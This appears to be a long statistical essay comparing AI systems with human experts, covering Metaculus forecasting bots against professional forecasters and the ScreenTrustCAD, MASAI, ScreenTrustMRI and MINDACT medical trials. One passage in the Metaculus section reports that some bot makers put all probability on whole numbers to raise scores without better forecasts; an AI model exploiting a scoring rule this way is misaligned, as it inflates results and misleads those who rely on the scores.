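The professionals won clearly in three of the first four seasons, and the bots showed no sign of catching up. By spring 2026, most of the gap had closed. The intervals for April–June 2025 and spring 2026 do not overlap, so the change is unlikely to be luck. Metaculus lists no comparison with professionals for the months in between, so it is unclear how suddenly the bots improved.

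Better language models probably account for much of the improvement. Metaculus surveyed the bot makers after the spring season, and the ten most successful outside makers who replied had all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. The programs built around the models may have helped too. In earlier seasons at least one of Metaculus' own simple bots usually reached the top ten, but in spring the best of them came 18th.

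In summer the gap was just 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The p-value is not the probability that the teams are equally good.

The summer result is closer to zero than the spring one, but less precise. Its score and p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The summer sample had an 80% chance, the usual standard, of detecting a true gap of about 9 points, which is the difference in score between giving the correct outcome 60% and giving it 55%. It would often have missed a smaller gap. The spring sample had the same chance of detecting a gap of about 5 points.

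The results from both seasons rule out a gap as large as the one in mid-2025. Metaculus did not set a non-inferiority margin in advance. If the margin had been 5 points, the bots would have narrowly met it in spring and missed it in summer. Metaculus warns readers not to mistake the spring result for a tie.

Reports of the change came late. In July 2026, Good Judgment pointed out that by Metaculus' own account the professionals had led every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That statement, from Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), covered only the seasons up to mid-2025. All the spring questions had resolved by the end of May, but Wilson's analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), did not appear until 2 September. Good Judgment's other objection, that Metaculus' questions are all short-term, still holds. A bot that can forecast next month's petrol price may be much worse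 at forecasting the next decade.

### Strong individuals and a weak crowd

Two of the summer results look odd given a gap of 0.26 points. When Wilson ranked bots and professionals individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. When he combined all 274 bots into one team, it scored −12.08, about as badly as the 2024 bot team.

The individual ranking doesn't show how much the bots gain from working as a team. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The professionals already had some of this benefit as individuals because, unlike the bots, each could read nine colleagues' forecasts and arguments before settling on a number.

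The ranking also depends on how many questions each entrant answered, because Metaculus ranks by total points. In spring, professionals took nine of the top ten places. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut came 15th after answering 71 of the 99 questions, but its average score would have put it fifth, ahead of six professionals. The 95% interval for that average runs from about 11 to 35 points, and the professionals' intervals are also wide, so these results are too uncertain to say confidently that the best professional is better than the best bot.

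The poor result from combining all 274 bots shows the limits of combining forecasts. Averaging cancels errors only when forecasters make different ones. The earlier formula for correlated questions also applies to correlated forecasters. If the errors of any two bots had a correlation of 0.7 (an illustrative figure), ten equally good bots would count as only about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more would barely help. A high correlation is plausible because many of the leading bots use the same family of language models.

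The formula also assumes that all the bots are equally good, but each bot added from further down the ranking is likely to be weaker than the last. After the first few, there is little error left to cancel, and the weaker bots start to pull the median towards their own forecasts. In spring, teams of two to ten bots had similar results. Larger teams did worse as they grew to about 50 bots, and the results changed little after that. Metaculus had entered 65 of its own bots in that field, all with the same prompt, to compare different language models and search tools rather than to win.

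The near-parity in 2026 therefore applies to ten bots with good records. Someone who picked a bot at random, or used the median forecast of all available bots, should expect worse forecasts than the professionals'.

### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete on the same leaderboard. According to Astral Codex Ten, it has about fifty questions a season. In the spring 2026 season, humans finished first and second, and Preseen's AI system finished third.

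Bots were doing better in the summer Cup as of 20 August, when the contest was still running. De Neufville reports that they held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two humans with 621 and 588, then cassi with 557 and a bot called manticAI with 533. The autumn Cup, which Metaculus (2026) opened on 28 August, runs until 1 January 2027.

A finish near the top shows that a bot can compete with good human forecasters over a season. But the gaps between places are often too small to show who forecasts better. The bot laertes led the best human by 40 points, or 0.8 points a question if all fifty questions had counted. The spring comparison between bots and professionals used twice as many questions, and its result was still uncertain by about 3.6 points either way.

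A good rank can also depend heavily on the size of the field. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of the platform's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But most of the entrants it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. Among the 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of them, the bot was also 33rd, in the bottom half.

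De Neufville calls such finishes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". In the Cup, the human side is whoever chooses to enter, and people notice the bots that did well. FutureEval is much better evidence about which side is more accurate, because it selects both teams by a rule and measures the average gap between them on identical questions, with a confidence interval.

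### Questions on which the teams differed

Metaculus chose the professionals' questions at random, so they are representative of the tournament but were not selected for the disagreements that could show which team forecasts better. Its spring analysis doesn't break down the scores by how far apart the teams' forecasts were.

The confidence intervals give a rough, indirect measure of how much the two teams disagreed. If both teams always gave the same forecast, every head-to-head score would be zero, so a wide spread of scores is a sign of disagreement. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of scores on individual questions fell from about 42 points in April–June 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026, which suggests that the two teams' forecasts had moved much closer together. A score of 18 is roughly what results when one team gives the eventual outcome a 50% chance and the other gives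 it 60%.

This makes it harder to find out which team is better. When two forecasts are fairly close and one of them is exactly right, its expected lead in log score is about half the variance of the difference. With a standard deviation of 0.18, this is 0.18²/2 = 0.016, or 1.6 points per question on Metaculus' scale. The professionals could have expected to win by only about that much in spring, even if their probabilities had been exactly right. Detecting that lead reliably would take around 1,000 questions, or about ten seasons. The estimate is rough, since a few extreme forecasts could change it severalfold.

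The evidence also seems to depend heavily on a few large disagreements. In spring the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time, so anyone who only counted wins would have concluded that the professionals were better.

But counting wins can favour the less accurate forecasters. Suppose each event in a series has a 10% chance of happening, and the bots correctly say 10% while the professionals say 5%. The professionals win by about 5 points whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 90% of the questions. The bots win the other 10% by about 69 points, which puts them 2 points ahead on average. The head-to-head average is therefore the right measure, although a handful of surprises can swing it.

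In Metaculus's breakdown of the spring scores by question type, the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric questions. A year earlier, it had scored −14.8, −32.9 and −23.2, respectively. Metaculus advises against reading much into these figures because the professionals answered only 27 numeric questions and 9 multiple-choice questions in spring.

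Numeric questions have also given bots a technical advantage. When the answer had to be a whole number, some bot makers put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without improving the forecasts. A person drawing a curve on a screen can't easily do the same. Metaculus now converts such questions to a different format when it finds them.

Metaculus often shares its data with researchers, so an outside analyst could produce the missing breakdown by applying the 20-point rule suggested earlier to each season's questions and scoring only the ones that meet it.

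## ScreenTrustCAD: mammograms on which AI and radiologists disagreed

In breast screening, unlike in hurricane forecasting or on Metaculus, the experts' judgment can affect when the outcome becomes known. A woman has further tests after a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) only if radiologists decide to call her back, so when an AI system suspects cancer and they don't, it may take years to find out whether she has it. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, recorded nearly 1,900 such disagreements between April 2021 and June 2022.

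### Three readers and a consensus discussion

Two radiologists already read every mammogram at the hospital, each without seeing the other's verdict. If either finds something suspicious, two radiologists hold a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. A recalled woman has more imaging. If the suspicion remains, she has a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample for cancer.

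Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, added an AI system, Lunit's Insight MMG, as a third reader. The radiologists could not see its results when they first read a mammogram. A flag from any of the three readers led to a consensus discussion. The AI system scores each mammogram for how abnormal it looks, and a score above 53.4 counted as a flag. The researchers fixed this threshold before the first woman took part, so all three verdicts were on record before anyone had a diagnosis.

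Flagging a mammogram is a much weaker claim than saying the woman has cancer. Screening found cancer in about 0.5% of the women, while the two radiologists between them flagged 7.4% and the AI system flagged 5.7%, so most flags on both sides had to be false alarms. Because the radiologists gave no probabilities, Brier scores can't be calculated for them, and the trial can show only how often each reader's flags led to a cancer diagnosis.

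ScreenTrustCAD mainly tested whether the hospital could replace one of the two radiologists with the AI system. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 15% fewer cancers, because an earlier study had found a gap of that size between the least and most sensitive quarters of radiologists. One radiologist with the AI system led to 261 cancer diagnoses, 4% more than the 250 from two radiologists. The 95% confidence interval ran from no difference to 9% more, well inside the margin.

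The AI system alone led to 246 diagnoses. It flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist flagged, and it missed 23 that at least one radiologist flagged. McNemar's test on those 42 cases gives a p-value of about 0.5, so they are no evidence that either the AI system or the pair of radiologists was better.

### The disagreements

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues sorted the mammograms of 54,991 women by which readers, AI or human, had flagged them. The group was slightly smaller than in the 2023 paper and had fewer cancers. The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who had cancer.

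| Who flagged | Flags | Recalled | Cancers found | Positive predictive value | Cancers found, as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 400 | 137 | 34% | 28% |

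Judged by positive predictive value, the AI system's lone flags were more than six times as reliable as a radiologist's, but the consensus discussions recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI system alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone. Recalling only the most suspicious cases raises the share of recalled women who have cancer. At the 14.2% rate, the discussions would have recalled 267 women after AI-only flags instead of 86. If the extra 181 had all been healthy, the AI system's positive predictive value would have been 7%, about twice the radiologists' figure.

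Cancers were also about twice as common among all the AI system's flags, whether or not they led to a recall, as among all the radiologists' flags (1.0% against 0.5%). If the two sets of flags were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

### Claims that nobody checked

In consensus discussions, radiologists dismissed 1,800 of the flags raised only by the AI system. The women concerned had no immediate work-up, so the trial could not show how many of them had cancer. The same is true of 1,595 women flagged only by a single radiologist. This problem is called selective verification, which means that the claims checked are not a fair sample of all the claims. Here the radiologists' own opinion determined which of the AI system's claims were tested.

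The consensus radiologists could see the AI system's score and the area it had marked, and they knew that two colleagues had looked at the same images and found nothing. Dembrower and colleagues think this nudged them towards dismissing mammograms that only the AI system had flagged, in which case the trial underestimates the AI system. The researchers also suggested, in a comment quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that these mammograms may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist.

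This problem doesn't affect the trial's main result, which compares how many cancers the hospital would find with each pair of readers. When a flag is dismissed, the hospital finds no cancer. Nobody checked the 49,502 women without any flag either, so the trial can't show what share of all cancers each pair found. But the total number of cancers is the same for both pairs, so the ratio of their shares equals the ratio of their counts.

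It is harder to tell who was right about the disputed mammograms. With no assumptions about the dismissed women, anywhere from 1% to 96% of the AI-only flags could have been cancers, and anywhere from 0.5% to 86% of the radiologist-only flags. The radiologist-only flags would have the higher cancer rate only if the women dismissed after them had about ten more undetected cancers than the women dismissed after AI-only flags, who were a larger group. For example, if the dismissed AI-only group had no cancers, the dismissed radiologist-only group would need at least ten, which would make the rates 19 in 1,858 for the radiologists and 19 in 1,886 for the AI system.

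The mammograms with two flags give a much firmer answer. One radiologist had flagged each of them, and either the AI system or the other radiologist, but not both, had supplied the second flag. Of the women whose second flag came from the AI system, 9.7% had a known cancer, compared with 1.4% of those whose second flag came from the other radiologist. To reverse that order, at least 52 of the 269 women whom both radiologists had flagged but a consensus discussion had cleared (19%) would need to have had cancer, which is far more than anyone would expect in that group. These cases are the trial's best evidence that the AI system's flag was a stronger sign of cancer than a second radiologist's.

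### Dismissed flags in Norway

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of how many cancers can be missed when flagged mammograms are dismissed. The study followed 487,118 women screened in Norway between 2006 and 2017 for two years after screening. Two radiologists scored each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a score of 2 or more from either led to a consensus discussion.

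Of the 27,008 women whom one radiologist had flagged but who were cleared after discussion, 340 (1.3%) were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Some had interval cancers, diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next scheduled one, and the others had cancers found at the next screening. Compared with women whom neither radiologist had flagged, the women cleared after discussion had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer at the next screening.

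Not all of the 340 cancers are evidence that the radiologist who raised the flag was right. About 0.5% of the women with no flag were also diagnosed with cancer within two years, and at that rate about 150 of the 340 would have occurred anyway. Martiniussen and colleagues add that a later cancer may be in the other breast or in a different part of the same one.

If the dismissed flags in Stockholm included missed cancers at the Norwegian rate of 1.3%, there would be about 23 missed cancers among the AI-only flags and 20 among the radiologist-only flags. In total, 2.2% of the AI-only flags and 1.6% of the radiologist-only flags would then have been cancers, and more than half of the cancers among the AI-only flags would have gone undetected at the time. For the radiologist-only flags to have the higher percentage, the rate of missed cancers would have to be about 2.1% among the radiologists'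 dismissed flags while staying at 1.3% among the AI system's. However, the Norwegian flags all came from people, so they can't show whether missed cancers are more or less common among an AI system's dismissed flags than among a radiologist's.

### Waiting for the answer

The simplest remedy is to follow the women whose flags were dismissed until the next screening round and count the cancers. Dembrower and colleagues planned to do this after 23 months, a period that ended in May 2024 for the last women screened. In March 2025 they said the analysis was still to come, and they had apparently not published it by early December 2026. In December 2024 Lunit announced what it called follow-up findings from the trial, but these covered the hospital's first year of using the AI system in routine screening (ITN, 2024), not the flags dismissed during the trial.

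A follow-up should also check whether each cancer appears in the area the AI system marked. For all 19 cancers that only the AI system flagged, the marked area matched the biopsy site. The match is often worse for cancers found later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that an AI system flagged the earlier mammograms of 25% of women who went on to have an interval cancer, but marked the exact lesion in only 58% of those cases. Researchers who counted every later cancer as a success for the flag would credit the system with many lucky hits.

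Some interval cancers are also too new to have been visible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier scans of 46 women with interval cancers and classed 41% as true negatives, meaning that the scans showed no sign of the cancer and a reader who didn't flag them made no mistake.

If no cancer appears, the AI's flag may still have been right, because a slow-growing tumour can be missed at the next screening too. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, counted a high AI score as a false alarm only after two further negative rounds, which could take up to six years. Feedback therefore takes at most about three months for a woman who is recalled, but several years for one who is not.

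### Examining dismissed women at once

A hospital could get a faster answer by examining a random sample of the women whose flags were dismissed, so that the radiologists' opinion doesn't affect who is checked. Suppose it examined 360 of the 1,800 women with dismissed AI-only flags, or one in five, and found 5 cancers. The estimate for all 1,800 would be 25 cancers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 58. Sampling one in five women from both the AI-only and radiologist-only groups could not show which group had ten more cancers, because at the Norwegian rate the margin of error on the difference would be about 26. To detect a difference that small, the hospital would have to examine or follow up nearly everyone in both groups.

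*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm that came close to this design with a different AI tool. The researchers used the tool to score mammograms from women with a negative screening result. They invited women with scores in about the top 7%, and 34% of those invited took part. They randomly assigned half of the participants to an MRI scan, which detects breast cancer more reliably than a mammogram. The scans found 36 cancers in 559 women, or 6.4%. An earlier Dutch trial that selected women for MRI because they had very dense breast tissue found cancer in 1.65%.

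The trial's main results followed in November 2026. They concern "early detection failure", meaning an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, the rate was 26.1 per 1,000 women without the extra MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*). Among women whom the tool had rated low risk, the rate was just under 3 per 1,000 (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*).

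The group without MRI is the closest available substitute for the missing ScreenTrustCAD follow-up. Radiologists had cleared these women, but the AI tool had given them high scores, and late-detected cancers were about nine times as common among them as among women with low scores. But a high score doesn't always contradict the radiologists, because it also reflects a woman's general risk and tissue that could hide a tumour. A radiologist could agree about both and still see nothing suspicious. The women had also volunteered, so they may have differed from those who declined.

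### Overdiagnosis

All these comparisons treat a reader as right if a pathologist found cancer. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her to treatment she doesn't need. An AI system that mainly found such cancers would score well in the table even though using it would harm patients.

The totals in the 2023 paper imply that 8 of the 19 cancers that only the AI system flagged were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Of the 23 cancers that the AI system missed, only 4 were in situ. This gives some reason for concern, because although some in situ cancers later become invasive, others never would. The numbers are small enough for the difference to be chance. It may also reflect how subtle the findings were, since in Norway 25% of the cancers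 that only one radiologist flagged were in situ, compared with 16% of those that both flagged.

The most clearly dangerous cancers either were invasive and larger than 2 cm or had spread to the lymph nodes. They made up five of the 19 cancers that only the AI system flagged and four of the 23 that it missed.

Follow-up can't settle whether a particular woman was overdiagnosed, because doctors treat the cancers they find. Interval cancers are more informative, since they usually come to light through symptoms. Among dismissed women in Norway, only 3% of interval cancers were in situ. If a reader flags a spot, radiologists dismiss it in the consensus discussion, and an interval cancer then appears in the same place, the reader was very probably right about something that mattered. To find out whether detecting more cancers now prevents interval cancers later, researchers need a randomised comparison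 of screening policies.

### The threshold, the hospital and the product

The results also depend on where the researchers set the AI system's threshold. AuntMinnie shows the mammogram of a 49-year-old woman whose cancer only the AI system flagged, with a score of 54. If the threshold had been 55, no reader would have flagged her, and her cancer would not have appeared in the trial's results.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* illustrates how much the choice of threshold matters. When the threshold was set to flag 10% of examinations, the AI system flagged 93% of the cancers that screening had found and 38% of the interval cancers. When it was set to flag 1%, the system flagged 64% and 8%. With a lower threshold in Stockholm, the AI system would have flagged more cancers and raised more false alarms, and a smaller share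 of its flags would probably have been cancers.

The comparison in Stockholm was fairer than it might have been, because the AI system's threshold happened to produce almost equal numbers of disputed flags. The AI system alone raised 1,886, and only one of the two radiologists raised another 1,858. But the second total combines flags from both radiologists, so each raised only about half as many lone flags as the AI system. A fuller analysis would compare the readers across the whole range of AI scores.

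Dembrower and colleagues had chosen the threshold using 6,625 older mammograms from two Stockholm hospitals, including Sankt Göran. They expected one radiologist and the AI system to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, but the actual figure was 4%. They concluded that a hospital might have to adjust the threshold repeatedly once the system was in use. A threshold tuned to one hospital's images may work less well on another's.

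All the mammograms came from one make of X-ray machine, and the trial excluded women with breast implants. The 11 radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience, and one of them was Dembrower. The AI system had performed best in the team's earlier comparison of three commercial products, so the results may not apply to weaker systems. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs but had no role in the design or analysis.

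The hospital has since replaced one of its two radiologists with the AI system, so its routine records no longer show what a second radiologist would have flagged. Repeating the comparison with a newer version of the software would require bringing the second radiologist back.

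## MASAI: randomising women to screening with or without AI

Once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can find out what it would have done if left alone. The same problem affects any medical prediction that people act on. Suppose an AI system warns that a patient is likely to have a heart attack, her doctor prescribes a drug, and she stays well. Either the drug worked or the warning was wrong, and her medical record looks the same in both cases.

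Scoring such predictions in the usual way can even make the wrong side win. Suppose an AI system gives every patient in a group a 30% chance of a heart attack within ten years, and the cardiologists say 10%. Without treatment, 30% would be right. But every patient takes a drug that halves the risk, so 15% have a heart attack. The AI system's forecast is 15 points too high and the cardiologists' is 5 points too low, so the cardiologists get the better Brier score even though the AI system was right about the risk without treatment.

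Randomisation avoids this problem by comparing policies instead of predictions. Researchers randomly assign patients to one of two ways of making decisions, such as with or without an AI system, and count how many in each group come to harm. Any treatment that follows is part of the policy, so it no longer distorts the comparison. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, did this for breast screening.

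### The two policies

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Women came for routine screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and only 0.2% opted out. After a radiographer had taken a woman's mammogram, a computer assigned it at random to one of two groups. Neither she nor the radiographer knew which group it was in. The 16 radiologists knew, but each rolled a die before every reading session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

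In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. The second could see the first one's verdict, unlike in ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial.

In the other group, Transpara, an AI system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start, but for scores of 8 and above, they read the mammogram before turning on the system's marks for suspected cancer. They had instructions to recall women with scores in about the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI system never recalled or cleared anyone by itself.

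Unlike the ScreenTrustCAD team, the MASAI researchers showed radiologists the AI system's results during the first reading. They hoped radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on mammograms the system rated low-risk and look more closely at those it rated high-risk.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers. The researchers registered a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out a larger increase. They accepted the possibility of some extra missed cancers because the new policy would save radiologists so much time. They calculated that 100,000 women would give the trial at least an 80% chance of passing if the policies were equally good.

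### The results

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The counts of screen-detected cancers, false alarms and readings come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall.

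| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval cancer rates correspond to 82 women screened with AI and 93 screened without it, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its 20% margin and would have failed with a margin of 15%. The reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

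Some reports described the interval-cancer result less carefully. Hall (2026) introduces *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* by saying that the researchers noted "significant decreases" in interval cancers. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026) first says that Transpara "contributed to a 12% reduction" and only later calls it "descriptive". If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

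The difference in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031), but the AI group also had more known cancers (420, against 355 in the control group). Two random groups of this size should have about the same number, and chance would produce such a gap only about 2% of the time. AI-supported reading therefore probably found some cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening, or later, or never. All of these count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. Without the 65 extra cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would be about 77%, so the fall in interval cancers explains only about half of the improvement.

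Whether the extra cancers mattered depends on their type. Hernström and colleagues reported three of the least aggressive in situ cancers in each group, but 32 of the most aggressive with AI and 20 without. There were also more invasive cancers of 2 cm or less with AI, 226 compared with 168. This looks more like early detection than overdiagnosis. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 without AI to 100 with it, and these usually grow slowly. If the extra cancers were only found earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screenings.

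The clearest benefit was less work for radiologists, who did 44% fewer readings with almost the same number of false alarms. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist does 50 readings an hour, at which speed this would save about 970 hours.

### Nearly five years to a result

Women under 55 in Sweden have a mammogram every 18 months and older women every two years, so an interval cancer can take up to two years to appear. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) examined 429 interval cancers from southern Sweden, 57% of which were diagnosed more than a year after screening. The MASAI researchers also allowed six months for late reports to reach the cancer registry.

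| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 April 2021 | First women enrol |
| 28 July 2022 | Enrolment reaches 80,000 |
| 3 August 2022 | US regulator clears Transpara 1.7.2 |
| 20 September 2022 | Researchers receive the interim safety results and continue |
| 7 December 2022 | Last women enrol |
| 2023 | Interim results published |
| 25 November 2024 | US regulator clears Transpara 2.1.0 |
| December 2024 | Two years of follow-up end |
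| 3 February 2025 | Full results on cancers found at screening published |
| January 2026 | Interval cancer results published |

The interim check was meant to protect the women, since most mammograms in the AI group had only one human reader. The researchers could have halted the trial if screening had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual 5. It found 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without.

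AI-supported reading had found 20% more cancers by the interim analysis and 29% more by the end of the trial. The counts imply that among the last 26,000 women, screening found about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use and trust the system. The change could also be due to chance, since random variation would produce one that large about one time in six. Lång, who led the trial and read some of the mammograms, was the only radiologist who knew the interim results.

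A trial designed to compare deaths would need many more women and probably more than a decade. Three to nine years after diagnosis, 35 of the 429 women in the earlier Swedish study had died of breast cancer or had seen it spread to distant organs. At that rate, the 175 interval cancers in MASAI would lead to about 14 such cases, or seven in each group. Women whose cancers were found at screening can also die of them, but they generally have a better prognosis.

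### An old version of the software

MASAI tested Transpara 1.7.0. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2022) cleared version 1.7.2 while women were still enrolling. That update may have made little difference here. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study, cites the manufacturer as saying that even version 1.7.3 has the same algorithm as 1.7.0.

Version 2.1.0 is a bigger change. The company altered the algorithm to improve detection and added a comparison with the woman's earlier mammograms, according to the summary published by the FDA (2024). The FDA cleared this version 14 months before the main MASAI result appeared. Applied Radiology's *Transpara Nets New FDA Clearance for Breast AI* (2024), a company news release, says the version also had the CE mark required for sale in the European Union.

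Hospitals switch to new versions at different times. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes an American centre that introduced version 1.7.4-A in March 2024 and was still using it in February 2025. For such a hospital, the MASAI result is still fairly direct evidence. A hospital that buys version 2.1.0 has to combine a randomised trial of the old algorithm with weaker evidence about the new one. For the US clearance, the company tested the new version on 10,207 stored examinations, 1,350 of them from women with cancer.

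The MASAI researchers planned for this problem by keeping the trial's mammograms, so that they can run newer versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with what happened to each woman. This is much faster than a new trial, but it is retrospective. It can show that a new version would have given a high score to a mammogram taken before an interval cancer, but not whether a radiologist who saw that score would have recalled the woman.

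The earlier Swedish study ran Transpara 1.5.0 on the mammograms that preceded the 429 interval cancers. In 83 cases (19%), the system gave the top score and marked the right place, and radiologists could see at least a faint sign of the cancer in hindsight. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues treated 19% as the most that AI could have prevented at that threshold, because radiologists sometimes dismiss a correct mark. The 12% reduction in interval cancers in MASAI is consistent with that limit, but its confidence interval is too wide to confirm it.

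### When the radiologist overrules the AI

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. It did not test whether the radiologist or the AI is right when they disagree, which happened often. The AI system put 655 mammograms in its extra-high-risk category. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them, leaving about 400 who were not recalled.

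In the interim results, 136 of the 189 women recalled from this category (72%) had cancer. But the radiologists chose whom to recall, so we can learn little from this figure about the women they did not recall. The same selective verification affected ScreenTrustCAD.

The difference between the two groups can't settle the matter either, because the AI policy changed several things at once. Radiologists saw a risk score, could turn on marks, had instructions about the highest scores and usually worked without a second reader. They may have found more cancers because the marks pointed them to spots they would have missed. If so, they agreed with the AI system as soon as they looked, and they could still have been right nearly every time they overruled it.

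### Randomising only the disputed cases

A trial can test the disagreements directly. The AI and the human expert each record a verdict on every patient without seeing the other's. When the verdicts match, doctors act on them as usual. When they differ, a computer randomly chooses which one the doctors will follow, and researchers later compare outcomes between the patients assigned to the AI's verdict and those assigned to the expert's.

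Randomising only the patients on whom the AI system and the doctors disagree requires far fewer people, because the other patients get the same care under either policy and add only noise. Suppose the AI system and the doctors disagree about 5% of patients. Among these, 4% come to harm if doctors follow their own verdict and 2% if they follow the AI system's. Among everyone else, 1% come to harm. A trial that randomised all patients to one policy or the other would compare harm rates of 1.15% and 1.05%, and would need about 340,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that randomised only the disputed patients would need about 2,300. The AI system and the doctors would have to assess about 45,000 people to find that many, but only the 2,300 would need follow-up.

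The largest example of this design is MINDACT, a breast cancer trial in which neither of the methods compared was an AI system. Many women have chemotherapy after surgery to prevent the cancer from returning, although most of those with early cancers would stay well without it. MINDACT began in 2007 and compared two ways of deciding who needs chemotherapy. One was a modified version of Adjuvant! Online, a program that estimated risk from standard clinical facts such as the tumour's size and grade and whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The other was MammaPrint, a test that measures the activity of 70 genes in the tumour.

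*70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer* (Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which enrolled 6,693 women at 112 hospitals in nine European countries. Women had chemotherapy if both methods rated them high-risk and went without it if both rated them low-risk. When the methods disagreed, a central computer randomly chose which one to follow. Doctors had to enrol each patient before they knew which treatment she would get, so they could not exclude someone because they disliked her assignment.

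The most important dispute concerned 1,550 women with high clinical risk and low genomic risk. The researchers had set a target for those who went without chemotherapy. The 95% confidence interval for the share alive and free of distant metastases (cancer that has spread to other organs) after five years had to lie entirely above 92%. In the first results, published in 2016, the share was 94.7%, with an interval from 92.5% to 96.2%, so the gene test passed.

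But this target did not depend on the random assignment. It showed that these women did well without chemotherapy, but they might have done even better with it. The randomised comparison was a secondary aim, and at five years it was too small to be conclusive. Outcomes were 1.5 percentage points better with chemotherapy, and the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of metastasis or death over time, was 0.78, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.21.

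With longer follow-up, the benefit of chemotherapy became statistically significant. At eight years, 92.0% of the women assigned to chemotherapy were alive and free of distant metastases, compared with 89.4% of those assigned to go without. The hazard ratio was 0.66, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.92. The treatment recommendation based on the clinical method had therefore been partly right.

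A difference of 2.6 percentage points means that about 38 women would need chemotherapy for one to benefit within eight years. According to *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer*, chemotherapy also causes severe heart failure in about 0.5% of patients and acute leukaemia in another 0.5%. Two women who accept these numbers could still make different choices about having chemotherapy.

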